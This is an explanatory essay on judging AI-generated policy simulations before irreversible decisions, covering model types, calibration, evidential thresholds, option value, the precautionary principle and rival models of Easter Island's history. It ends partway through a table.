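# How far to trust AI-generated policy simulations that recommend irreversible action

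## What an AI policy simulation is and how it arrives at a recommendation

A policy simulation is a computer model that analysts run under different policies to compare their predicted effects. Finance ministries use these models to estimate who would gain or lose from a tax change. Epidemiologists use them to compare vaccination plans, and fisheries scientists use them to compare catch limits. The practice is decades old, but AI systems can now do much of the work. They can write the code, fit the model to data, simulate the people in it, search through very large numbers of possible policies and draft the advice for ministers.

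A mistake in that advice matters more if the policy cannot be reversed. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects soon enough to matter and without unacceptable expense or harm. A government can usually reverse a tax change at the next budget, but it cannot take back a species released into the wild. Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth cull, which relied on epidemic models, was also irreversible.

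### Three kinds of simulation

In an equation-based or rule-based model, somebody writes down how the parts of the system affect each other, and the computer works out the consequences. For example, PolicyEngine UK, an open-source model of the British tax and benefit system, applies that system's rules to each household in a survey and adds up the results. Other rule-based models give simple instructions to many simulated individuals, or agents. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (Chen, 2026) uses the example of Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which sharply divided neighbourhoods emerge even though households have only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. Anyone can read Schelling's rule, change the strength of the preference and run the model again. An AI system may write the code of such a model or tune its numbers, but people can still inspect the rules.

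A statistical model relies on patterns in past records instead of such rules, and an algorithm finds those patterns and extends them to new cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gives an example in its chapter *AI in policy evaluation*. Britain levied a carbon tax on all fossil-fired power plants, which left no untaxed plants for comparison, so the economists Abrell, Kosch and Rausch combined machine learning with economic theory to predict what would have happened without the tax. Such predictions are reliable only to the extent that the new case resembles the past, and a new policy often changes the behaviour that produced the old patterns.

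The newest kind is the generative agent simulation, in which language models play the people. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has built a smaller, related tool, an app named Echo. The agency's *Before It Goes Public* describes how an official pastes in a draft announcement and AI personas, based on transcripts of real focus groups, react to it. The agency tried a sample announcement of a $2 billion scheme to co-fund pay rises for lower-wage workers. The persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost, and the persona of a critical intellectual asked what would change once the three years of funding ended.

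This approach is attractive because nobody had to write a rule for either response. Chen points out that a user of a rule-based model can trace an outcome back to an assumption, but that this link is no longer transparent in a generative agent simulation. Researchers also have to test the agents against real people to find out whether they behave like the people they represent.

### From data to advice

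Suppose an invasive weed is choking a river basin and an environment ministry asks an AI system what to do. The system builds a simulation, tries many policies in it and recommends a basin-wide release of a foreign insect that eats the weed. Once the insect is released, nobody can recall it. The example is invented, but each step from question to recommendation has a counterpart in real systems.

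The work starts with maps of the weed, counts of native plants, and laboratory records of what the insect eats. Sampling and measurement errors enter at this stage. For example, surveyors may have mapped only the banks they could reach by road. Tax modellers face a milder version of this problem. *HMT: Policy Engine UK*, a transparency record from HM Treasury dated December 2024, explains that the household survey such models often use contains too few high earners, and that respondents under-report some kinds of income. PolicyEngine pools several years of the survey and adds copies of the households with new incomes, which a random forest (an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees) predicts from tax records. The dataset then mixes estimates with observations, and a later reader may not know which is which.

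A person or an AI system must also decide which variables, causes and equations belong in the model. Doubt about that choice is called structural uncertainty, and it is the hardest kind to see from the output. A model of the basin might have equations for the weed and the insect, and a term for how fast the insect eats the weed. If it has no equation for the native plants, no run will show the insect eating them.

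The next step is calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers in its equations, until its output matches known data. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about those numbers, such as how many eggs the insect lays or how quickly the weed regrows, when the analyst takes the equations as given. Calibration can also lead to overfitting, where the model matches accidental patterns in the known data that don't hold in new cases. An AI system that can try thousands of adjustments is more exposed to this risk because each adjustment is another chance to overfit.

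PolicyEngine, for example, calibrates its model by adjusting the weight given to each household in the survey. A procedure called gradient descent changes the weights in small steps to shrink the gap between the survey's totals and official statistics. The model's agreement with those statistics afterwards is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the procedure was designed to produce that agreement. Better evidence has to come from validation, which means testing whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, on evidence that its builders did not use to build it.

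The Treasury's pilot testing fell some way short of that. Officials compared PolicyEngine's results with those of the department's existing model, which they had checked against national accounts. For national insurance, a payroll contribution, almost 60% of the figures agreed to within 0.5%. The income tax figures matched less closely, and nobody directly evaluated the random forest. Even a proper validation can fail through leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model before the test. For instance, a language model that read about an epidemic during training can describe its course without predicting it.

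A simulation also needs scenarios, which are the conditions under which each policy is tested. For the basin, these might be wet years and dry years. Leaving out a scenario can cause errors, because a policy that would do badly in a drought isn't marked down for it if no drought was included.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that serves as the example from here on. The researchers looked for combinations of measures against three harms of generative AI in the media, including political manipulation. GPT-4, an earlier language model, had written three short stories for each harm to serve as scenarios. A language model rewrites each story as if a given set of measures were in force. A model that the researchers had aligned with lay people's ratings then scores how severe and how widespread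 the harm looks before and after the rewrite.

To rank the combinations, the system needs an objective, a single number for the computer to maximise. In simplified form, Barnett and colleagues used

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the fall in harm, C is the cost of the measures, and D is how strongly lay people want them. The fall in harm is itself a weighted sum, with 0.65 on severity and 0.35 on the number of people affected. The researchers, acting as a panel of experts, rated the costs themselves. The user chooses α, β and γ, and the choice matters a great deal. With equal weights the system selected only a few cheap and popular measures; with the emphasis on reducing harm it selected a large and varied set. Neither answer is a mistake. They express different values, and a reader who sees only the winning list cannot tell which values produced it.

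The objective introduces error when it poorly measures what people care about. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that M tracks perceived rather than actual harm reduction. It is a language model's estimate of how lay people would rate a story that a language model wrote. In the river basin, an objective that counts only hectares cleared of weed would give a perfect score to an insect that also stripped the native plants.

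The computer then searches for combinations of measures that score well. For political manipulation there were 31 possible measures, each either included or left out, which makes just over 2 billion combinations. That was too many to score, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the combinations that score well, mixes and alters them, and repeats. It finds good combinations but may miss the best one. Searching on this scale creates an error of selection, in which a policy may come out on top because a flaw in the model inflates its score. The search also cannot return an option that nobody put on the list, so if the list for the basin lacks "try the insect on an island first", the system will not propose it.

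In the last step, a person or an AI system turns the scores into a written recommendation. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, shows how far this process can be automated. It used multiple AI agents to evaluate 24 labour, welfare and tax measures under several degrees of disruption by AI, and it advocates a phased strategy centred on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level. A written recommendation can easily omit the ranges and conditions attached to the scores. Chen cites research by Hullman showing that people who make charts say they value showing uncertainty but commonly leave it out. The minister with the weed problem, for example, may read only "release the insect" and a figure for the expected benefit.

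### Forecasts and counterfactual claims

Some of a simulation's predictions are easy to check by waiting. "If nobody acts, the weed will cover 30% of the basin by next summer" is a forecast that we can check next summer, provided that nobody acts. "If we release the insect, the weed will retreat and the native plants will be unharmed" is a counterfactual claim. It describes what would happen under a policy that nobody has tried, so we can't confirm it by observation until someone tries the policy.

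Even trying a policy does not show for certain what it caused. After releasing the insect, the ministry would see what happened in the basin, but not what would have happened there without the release. If the weed retreated, a run of cold winters might be the cause. Evaluators normally address this problem by comparing places or people that received a policy with similar ones that did not. Where no comparison group exists, as with the British carbon tax, they must predict what would have happened without the policy, and any error in that prediction carries over into their estimate of the policy's effect. Irreversible policies are harder still to test, because the most informative test is to carry out the policy, which cannot then be undone.

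Chen argues that a policy simulation is more useful for exploration than for prediction, but grants that work on predictive accuracy matters and that exploration still needs reliable models. On this view, which draws on earlier work by Joshua Epstein and Steve Bankes, users vary the assumptions, see which ones change the outcome, and so understand the problem better. A conversational AI system encourages the opposite habit, because people ask it a question and judge the answer. The warning seems right, and exploration is a good use of a model while a choice is still open. But even after extensive exploration, whoever signs the order to release the insect relies on a prediction of what the insect will do.

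### What governments were doing in 2025 and 2026

Governments have used AI widely but have done little policy simulation with it. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government. Only 13 of the 36 (36%) used it to support policymaking, compared with 11 of 33 in the previous survey. The newer survey covers 2023 and 2024 and has no data for the United States or Germany, so the share by late 2026 may well be higher. *Trial and error reduction* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) puts the share at more than 60% of OECD governments, but it also counts forecasting and the design of public services.

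Even the 36% overstates the use of simulation. The OECD's own example of AI in policymaking is Parlex, a British research assistant that searches parliamentary records. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* reviewed 200 government projects and found them concentrated in public services, civic participation and justice, with few in policy evaluation. The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* does describe simulation tools, including PolicyEngine and a Dublin-led tool that estimates how innovation policies would affect different regions. It also describes how Parlex uses past debates to predict how members of parliament would receive a proposal.

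Several of the best-documented tools were pilots, or did something simpler than simulate a policy. The Treasury was not using PolicyEngine when it published its record in December 2024. GovTech Singapore describes its work on Echo as early testing and says the personas yield "hypotheses, not conclusions". Echo tests the wording of announcements, not the policies behind them. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports a pilot with 40 users at Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, but the tool finds and summarises published evidence rather than simulating policies.

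More ambitious plans had not yet been carried out. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved a system to monitor the effects of laws and recommend changes, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. A government white paper in January 2026 described a live digital replica of all the country's law, but Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* treats this as a vision not yet realised. In Britain, Mulgan (2026) proposed in *Knowledge Twins* that every ministry publish a regularly updated account of its beliefs about cause and effect.

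None of these cases involved an irreversible action based on an AI-built simulation, but the safeguards that would matter in such a case were patchy. In the OECD's survey, 14 of 36 countries required a risk assessment before deploying an AI system, and 10 reported measuring what their systems had achieved.

### The case for simulating first

The best argument for these tools starts from how governments decide without them. Laura Gilbert directs AI work at the Tony Blair Institute and once worked in the data science team at 10 Downing Street. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls more than one occasion when four men from the same school made a policy overnight, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning.

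Gilbert's main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies by results. It ran no pilot and overrode probation staff's objections. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company, so the ministry was paying for results it could not adequately measure. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

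Mulgan adds that every government action already rests on some model of cause and effect, even if nobody has written it down. A written model at least gives critics something to examine. Zhou and Liu, both computer scientists at Tsinghua University, argue that simulation lets a government find some of its mistakes before it commits, and that it could help avoid irreversible errors. Their example is Hangzhou, which models traffic before changing its signals and where average speeds have risen by about 15%. Traffic signals are close to an ideal case because the city can see the result within days and change the timings back.

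These arguments establish that a simulation may be better than what it replaces, but not how far to trust it. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits from Transforming Rehabilitation. A simulation built on the ministry's own assumptions might well have produced a similar figure, whereas a pilot or a serious hearing for probation staff had a better chance of exposing the trouble. Pignataro's *Predicting the Future?* (2026) summarises a 2025 talk in which Gilbert questioned the attempt to predict the future and argued that expert decisions often rest more on confidence than on accuracy. A simulation that looks precise can give decision-makers the same kind of confidence.

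### The insect release in numbers

The ministry with the weed problem has three options, which can be given simple scores. Releasing the insect scores 100 if the model is right and the insect controls the weed without harming anything else, but −400 if the model is wrong and the insect spreads to native plants. Doing nothing scores 0. The ministry can also try the insect on an isolated island before deciding about the basin, which lowers the score by 10.

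| Option | If the model is right | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release across the basin now | +100 | −400 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Island trial first | −10, plus the result of the later decision | −10, plus the result of the later decision |

The ministry has to work out two things from these figures, the evidential threshold and the value of waiting. The evidential threshold is the minimum probability of being right that would justify an action, given the harm that error and delay would do. The value of waiting, which economists call quasi-option value, is what the ministry gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

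## Setting how sure one must be before acting

Before releasing an insect that nobody can recapture, a ministry has to work out how sure it must be from what it stands to gain and lose. It might ask its modellers to be 95% sure, because scientists often treat a result as established once it passes a statistical test at the 5% level. But that figure is a convention and does not reflect the consequences of being wrong.

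### Why the evidence needed depends on the stakes

The philosopher Rudner gave the classic version of the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence about the drug, even if the statistical tests are identical. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

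Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner concluded that scientists must make value judgements in their work. Jeffrey (1956) disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, using the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The evidence that the batch is clean might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will fail either the vet or the doctor. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report a probability and let each of them decide.

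Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against the view.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a more practical difficulty. Before scientists have a probability to report, they make many choices that could be wrong, and the people who use the result never see those choices. One of the paper's examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have examined the same slides of liver tissue three times and arrived at different counts. In the third count,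 in 1990, seven experts could not agree and settled the doubtful slides by majority vote. Calling a borderline slide a tumour protects the public at a possible cost to industry, and calling it harmless does the reverse. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

A simulation of the river basin would involve similar choices. Somebody has to decide whether to discard an odd plant count, and whether an insect that nibbled a native plant in a laboratory cage was feeding on it. If an AI system settles such points while writing the code, perhaps nobody considers which mistake would be worse. Jeffrey's division of labour still seems the best starting point, with modellers supplying the probability and ministers the threshold. But given Douglas's objection, modellers should also list their judgement calls and say which way each one pushes the result. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy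 advisor makes value judgments*, goes further and argues that science advisers cannot avoid value judgements.

### The threshold when nothing more can be learned

Suppose that the ministry cannot run a trial and must either release the insect or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the model is right, G the gain from releasing the insect if it is, and L the loss if it is not. Both are measured against doing nothing. The expected value of the release, meaning its average result weighted by probability, is

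pG − (1 − p)L

Doing nothing scores 0, so the release is the better choice when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives the evidential threshold:

p > L / (G + L)

In the example, G is 100 and L is 400, so the threshold is 400/500, or 0.80. At that probability, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 80.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. If the loss would be as large as the gain, the threshold is 0.50. If it would be nine times as large, the threshold is 0.90, and at 99 times it is 0.99. Jeffrey pointed out that, in general, choosing between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in value. The ministry therefore doesn't have to put a price on a native plant, but it does have to say how large the loss would be relative to the gain.

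Medical researchers use the same formula. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* divides the loss from treating a healthy patient by the sum of that loss and the benefit of treating an ill one. The resulting threshold can differ widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* explains that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but may want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

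Irreversibility raises the threshold by making L larger. If the ministry could later remove the insect, and the damage and clean-up together came to only 50, the threshold would fall to 50/150, or about 0.33.

The ministry needs p to be the probability that the release would go well in the real basin, not the share of simulation runs in which it goes well. Suppose 97% of the runs end well, but there is a 10% chance that the model lacks an equation that matters. If the equation is missing and the release is then as likely to fail as to succeed, p is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.92. That would still justify the release if no trial were possible.

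### How a trial changes the threshold

Now suppose that the ministry can try the insect on an island first. Let c be the money spent on the trial plus the harm that the weed does in the meantime. Assume for now that the trial's result is always correct. The ministry then releases the insect only if it is safe, and the expected value of running the trial is pG − c.

Releasing the insect at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L. The term pG appears in both expressions, because the ministry gets the gain either way if the model is right. What remains is a comparison between the cost of the trial and the expected loss that it prevents. Immediate release is the best choice only if (1 − p)L is less than c, which means

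p > 1 − c/L

With c at 10, the threshold for immediate release is 1 − 10/400, or 0.975, up from 0.8 without the option of a trial. At p = 0.9, for example, releasing the insect at once has an expected score of 50, while running the trial first has an expected score of 80.

The trial is also a waste of money if the insect is too unlikely to work. It is worth running only if pG is greater than c, which means p must be above 0.10 when c is 10.

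| Trial | Do nothing if p is below | Run the trial if p is between | Release at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, costs 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Perfect, costs 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Perfect, costs 80 | 0.80 | no range left | 0.80 |
| Misses a quarter of bad outcomes, costs 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.967 | 0.967 |

A higher cost narrows the range of probabilities that justify a trial from both ends. If the weed would reach a second river during the trial, the cost might be 60, and a probability of 0.85 would then be enough to justify immediate release. At a cost of 80, the two limits meet at 0.80, the threshold without any trial. The general formula for this break-even cost is GL/(G + L), which is the most that any trial of this insect can be worth, however accurate it is.

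Real trials make mistakes. Suppose the island trial misses a quarter of bad outcomes, perhaps because the island lacks some of the basin's plants, but never rejects a safe insect. It then prevents only three quarters of the expected loss, so immediate release is best when 0.75 × (1 − p)L is less than c. The threshold for immediate release becomes 1 − 10/300, or about 0.967, barely lower than before. The lower limit changes much more, rising from 0.10 to 0.55, because an insect that passes may still be harmful. An imperfect trial can therefore be worth postponing a release for, even though a pass is a poor reason to approve an insect that seemed doubtful beforehand. If the trial also rejected one safe insect in ten, the threshold for immediate release would fall to about 0.94.

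Pauker and Kassirer worked out this three-way choice for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds treatment below a "testing" threshold, treats without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold, and tests in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to calculate both thresholds from the test's error rates.

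Anyone who says there is no time for a trial is claiming that c, the cost of delay, is high. In the example, c would have to rise from 10 to 80 before a perfect trial was no longer worth running. The ministry should ask for evidence of that cost, just as it asks for evidence that the insect is safe, especially if the estimate comes from the same simulation.

### The value of waiting

Environmental economists reached a similar result by studying the irreversible development of wild land (Arrow and Fisher, 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry, 1974, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*). An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of developing the land now with that of preserving it permanently. It leaves out the option of preserving the land for now and deciding later, when more is known about its value.

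The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Waiting one period and then clearing the forest yields a total value of 140. Waiting and then keeping it yields 320 if the forest turns out to be precious and 60 if it does not. A government that waits can keep a precious forest and clear an ordinary one, so it gets either 320 or 140. Committing to preservation from the start would yield 320 or 60, and clearing the forest at once would rule out the 320.

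The OECD defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus that of the better immediate choice. For the insect at p = 0.9, that is 80 − 50, or 30, after subtracting the cost of the trial. At p = 0.7, immediate release has a negative score, so the better immediate choice is to do nothing, and the quasi-option value is 60. At p = 0.98, the quasi-option value is −2, so the ministry should release the insect. These results don't assume a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses plain averages.

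*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the same reasoning to business investment. It concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of waiting for information. For the insect, this means that c must exceed (1 − p)L.

There are few estimates of how much waiting is worth in practice, and they vary. The OECD cites work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people by Corrigan and colleagues about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. In that survey, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement.

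The prospect of learning also does not always favour caution. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original result assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. The ministry can't assume this, because running the same simulation on the same data for another year will teach it nothing new about how the insect behaves in the wild. When people can learn only by acting, they gain information by taking a small first step rather than by waiting.

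The theory is also less clear about policies that can vary in amount, such as cuts in pollution. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that grows with total consumption. The prospect of better science has two opposite effects. People can consume more now, because they will be able to adjust once they know the danger. But they will also take larger risks later if the early news is good, and a prudent person prepares for that risk by consuming less now.

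Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning more later is a reason for restraint now only if prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. In one standard model of preferences, this requires a risk-aversion coefficient below 1. At 0.5, the prospect of learning is a reason to consume less now, and at 2 it is a reason to consume more. Gollier and colleagues also cite Kolstad's observation that precautions can be irreversible, since a firm that installs pollution controls and then learns that the pollution was harmless cannot quickly get its money back.

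Other economists think these exceptions are narrow. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still favour caution where the condition fails. They consider the true exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. One exception, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, arises when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Gollier and Treich, however, see only a weak economic basis for the general rule that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility.

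This dispute matters little for the insect, because Narain and colleagues accept that the 1974 result holds for all-or-nothing choices, and releasing an insect that breeds is close to one. An adviser on emissions or catch limits has more reason to be careful, and should work out the effect of learning in each case.

### Precautionary principles and the cost of delay

Laws and treaties often deal with irreversible harm through a precautionary principle instead of a calculation. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a fairly modest rule, since governments can act on incomplete evidence but should still consider the cost.

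Stronger versions require regulators to ban or control any activity that poses an uncertain risk of significant environmental harm. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, rejects these versions because they would make society worse off. He would still have regulators consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. In the formulas above, aversion to large harms raises L, and the value of learning more justifies a trial.

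The insect example shows why a precautionary principle is hard to use as a decision rule. Both the weed and the insect threaten irreversible damage, so the Rio wording supports releasing the insect before the science is certain and also supports stopping the release.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader criticism in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Time runs in only one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can go back and supply the oil those years would have had. Climate policy has serious irreversible effects on both sides, because early action commits money that nobody can recover and delay allows warming that may last for centuries. Inaction can do lasting harm in fisheries too, as it did when Canada's northern cod collapsed after years of excessive catches.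 Showing that one option is irreversible therefore doesn't settle the choice.

The formulas can allow for this if the ministry is honest about the consequences of doing nothing. Suppose the weed would wipe out a native fish and the insect would prevent it. Saving the fish is then part of G. If that raises G from 100 to 400, the threshold without a trial falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and if it raises G to 1,600, the threshold falls to 0.20. Any lasting damage the weed would do during a trial belongs in c.

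A vague principle is also open to abuse. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence and that governments can use the principle as a cover for protectionism. Stated values of G, L and c can also be manipulated, but critics can see and challenge them.

### When nobody can state the probability or the loss

The ministry may not have the numbers these formulas need. Jeffrey noted that many statisticians thought there were often no reasonable grounds for giving a hypothesis any probability. An AI system will usually supply a figure when asked, but the evidence may not support it.

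A rough range is often enough. If the ministry's advisers put p anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95, they should all favour a perfect trial with c = 10, because every estimate lies between 0.10 and 0.975. A rough estimate of the loss, L, can also be enough. At p = 0.9, immediate release beats that trial only if L is less than c/(1 − p), which is 100. Officials who cannot put a figure on the loss of the basin's native plants may still be confident that it would outweigh the benefit of controlling the weed, which is also scored at 100.

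If no trial is possible and the estimates fall on both sides of 0.80, the formula does not settle the choice. One alternative is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −400 for immediate release, −10 for a perfect trial and 0 for doing nothing, so under this rule one does nothing. That would hold even if the trial's worst outcome were only slightly below 0 and the insect was almost certainly safe. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent out to harm us, but he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise and said nobody had worked out when.

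The minimax rule seems reasonable for an irreversible loss of unknown probability, but it gives clear advice only if one option is safe. If the weed would destroy the native plants anyway, the worst outcome of doing nothing is no longer 0. A milder rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the choice that would have been best in hindsight. Immediate release could fall short of that choice by 400, doing nothing by 100 and a perfect trial by 10, so this rule favours the trial.

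People sometimes disagree about what counts as a loss or how much it matters. In the dioxin case, Douglas describes a conflict between the costs of regulation to industry and the harm of pollution to public health, and no experiment can show how much weight each deserves. Some losses are also hard to measure on the same scale as others. Sunstein argues that the extinction of a species may differ in kind from a financial loss without being infinitely bad. A ministry that takes this view could report the risk of extinction separately and set a separate limit on it, so that a large enough gain for farmers could not offset it.

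Where people can state their values, the ministry can calculate a threshold for each group. Suppose farmers in the basin put both the gain and the loss at 200, which gives a threshold of 0.50 without a trial. Conservationists put the gain at 100 and the loss at 1,900, which gives 0.95. If p is 0.9, the farmers want the release and the conservationists oppose it. Yet both groups should prefer a perfect trial costing 10, because it raises the threshold for immediate release to 0.95 for the farmers and about 0.995 for the conservationists. If no trial is possible, ministers have to decide whose values should prevail. More modelling would settle the dispute only if it moved p below 0.50 or above 0.95.

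## Checking whether rival models fit the same evidence

The ministry has to compare every threshold in the insect example with p, the probability that releasing the insect would go well. Modellers usually argue for a high p by showing that their model matches the weed maps and plant counts. But another model, with different equations, might match the same records just as well and predict that the insect will strip the native plants. The records would then give the ministry no reason to prefer the model that favours release.

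### Why a good match does not prove a model right

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that people can verify a model only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can interfere. By "verify" they mean show that the model is true. Groundwater, climate and ecosystems are open systems. Nobody can measure the rock under a valley at every point, measurements rest on assumptions, and a process the modellers left out may turn out to matter. Oreskes and colleagues expected the same of many biological, economic and AI models.

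A failed prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, although it may not show what. A successful prediction shows much less, because a model can match the data without being right. If a friend promises to stay at home when it rains, a visitor who finds the friend at home cannot conclude that it is raining, because the friend may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, different sets of equations can produce the same output, which scientists call non-uniqueness, and two mistakes in one model can cancel out. For example, a model that overstated both how many eggs the insect lays and how many insects die in winter might match every count from the insect's home country until the first mild winter.

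Observations can still confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable, and the confirmation grows with their number and variety. The ministry would probably learn more from one plant count in a drought than from several more in ordinary summers.

The record of groundwater models suggests that this is a practical problem as well as a logical one. Hydrologists have taken models that matched past data and compared their forecasts with what happened later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such studies, in which no model had predicted the future accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed unexpectedly.

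One reply is that a model need only be adequate for a stated purpose, not true. A group planning tests for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada took this view, and the purpose was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also asked who decides what is acceptable when modellers relax a standard that no model can meet.

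The reply still seems right, because otherwise nobody could justify using a model. But the purpose has to be the one that matters for the decision. For the insect, the purpose is to predict what it will eat in the wild, and a model that forecasts the weed's spread well may be useless for this. Somebody other than the modellers should also write down the required accuracy before the test.

### Easter Island: several histories from one record

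Easter Island (Rapa Nui) is a good example of non-uniqueness because researchers have modelled its history many times. When Dutch sailors reached this remote Pacific island in 1722, they found giant statues and almost no trees on land once covered by palm forest. Many writers concluded that the islanders had destroyed their forest and that their society had collapsed as a result.

Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, turned this story into a model with two equations. In simplified notation, they are

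change in S = rS(1 − S/K) − hSL

change in L = L(fhS − m)

S is the stock of forest and soil, and L is the number of people. The stock regrows at a rate r, which slows as the stock nears its maximum, K. Each person harvests a fraction h of the stock. The population would shrink at a rate m if people had nothing to harvest, and f measures how strongly the harvest raises population growth.

Brander and Taylor set K at 12,000 units, r at 4% per decade and m at 10% per decade. With their other values, the population grows whenever the stock is above 6,250 units, about half its maximum. Forty settlers who arrive at a full forest therefore multiply for centuries. By the time the stock has fallen to 6,250, there are too many people for the forest to recover, so they keep depleting it while their numbers fall. In the simulation, the population peaks at about 10,000 some 900 years after settlement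 and drops to about 3,800 by 1722. The usual estimate for that year was 3,000.

Brander and Taylor then raised r, the palms' growth rate, to 35% per decade and changed nothing else. With this change, the population levels off at about 42,000 with hardly any fall. They used this result to explain why Polynesian islands with faster-growing palms had no comparable crash. They took the match with Easter Island's past as tentative support for their theory, which was fair because they had chosen parameters consistent with what archaeologists then believed.

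Merico (2017), in *Models of Easter Island Human-Resource Dynamics*, reviewed about 30 articles. Most of the models shared a core that treated people as the predator and the forest as the prey. To this core, researchers had added tools, conflict, property rights, social classes and rats that eat palm seeds. The economic models generally produced a collapse unless the population grew slowly enough or the resource recovered quickly enough.

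Most of the models also assumed that people arrived between 400 and 800 and that the collapse came between 1200 and 1500. More recent studies date the first settlement to about 1200. If that date is right, Brander and Taylor's simulation, with its parameters unchanged, would not reach its peak population until about 2100. Merico warned that if settlement was late and the population stayed steady, the models of abrupt collapse would be "spectacularly ill-posed".

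Brandt and Merico, whose 2015 model is included in the review, instead asked whether their equations could reproduce each of the histories that scholars had proposed. The equations cover people, palms and rats, as well as farming and the diseases that Europeans brought after 1722. In the "ecocide" account, the islanders ruined themselves by overusing the forest. In the "genocide" account, they lived sustainably until Europeans brought disease and slavery. Brandt and Merico added a third possibility, a long, slow decline.

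The model reproduced all three histories. Merico reports that, apart from the disease settings, this took changes to only seven parameters, within reasonably small ranges. The table's last column adds the advice each history would have implied for the islanders in about 1300.

| History | Population in the simulation | Main cause of the fall | Implied advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecocide | Peaks at about 14,600 in the late 1600s, then crashes to below 2,000 | Loss of the forest | Stop clearing the forest |
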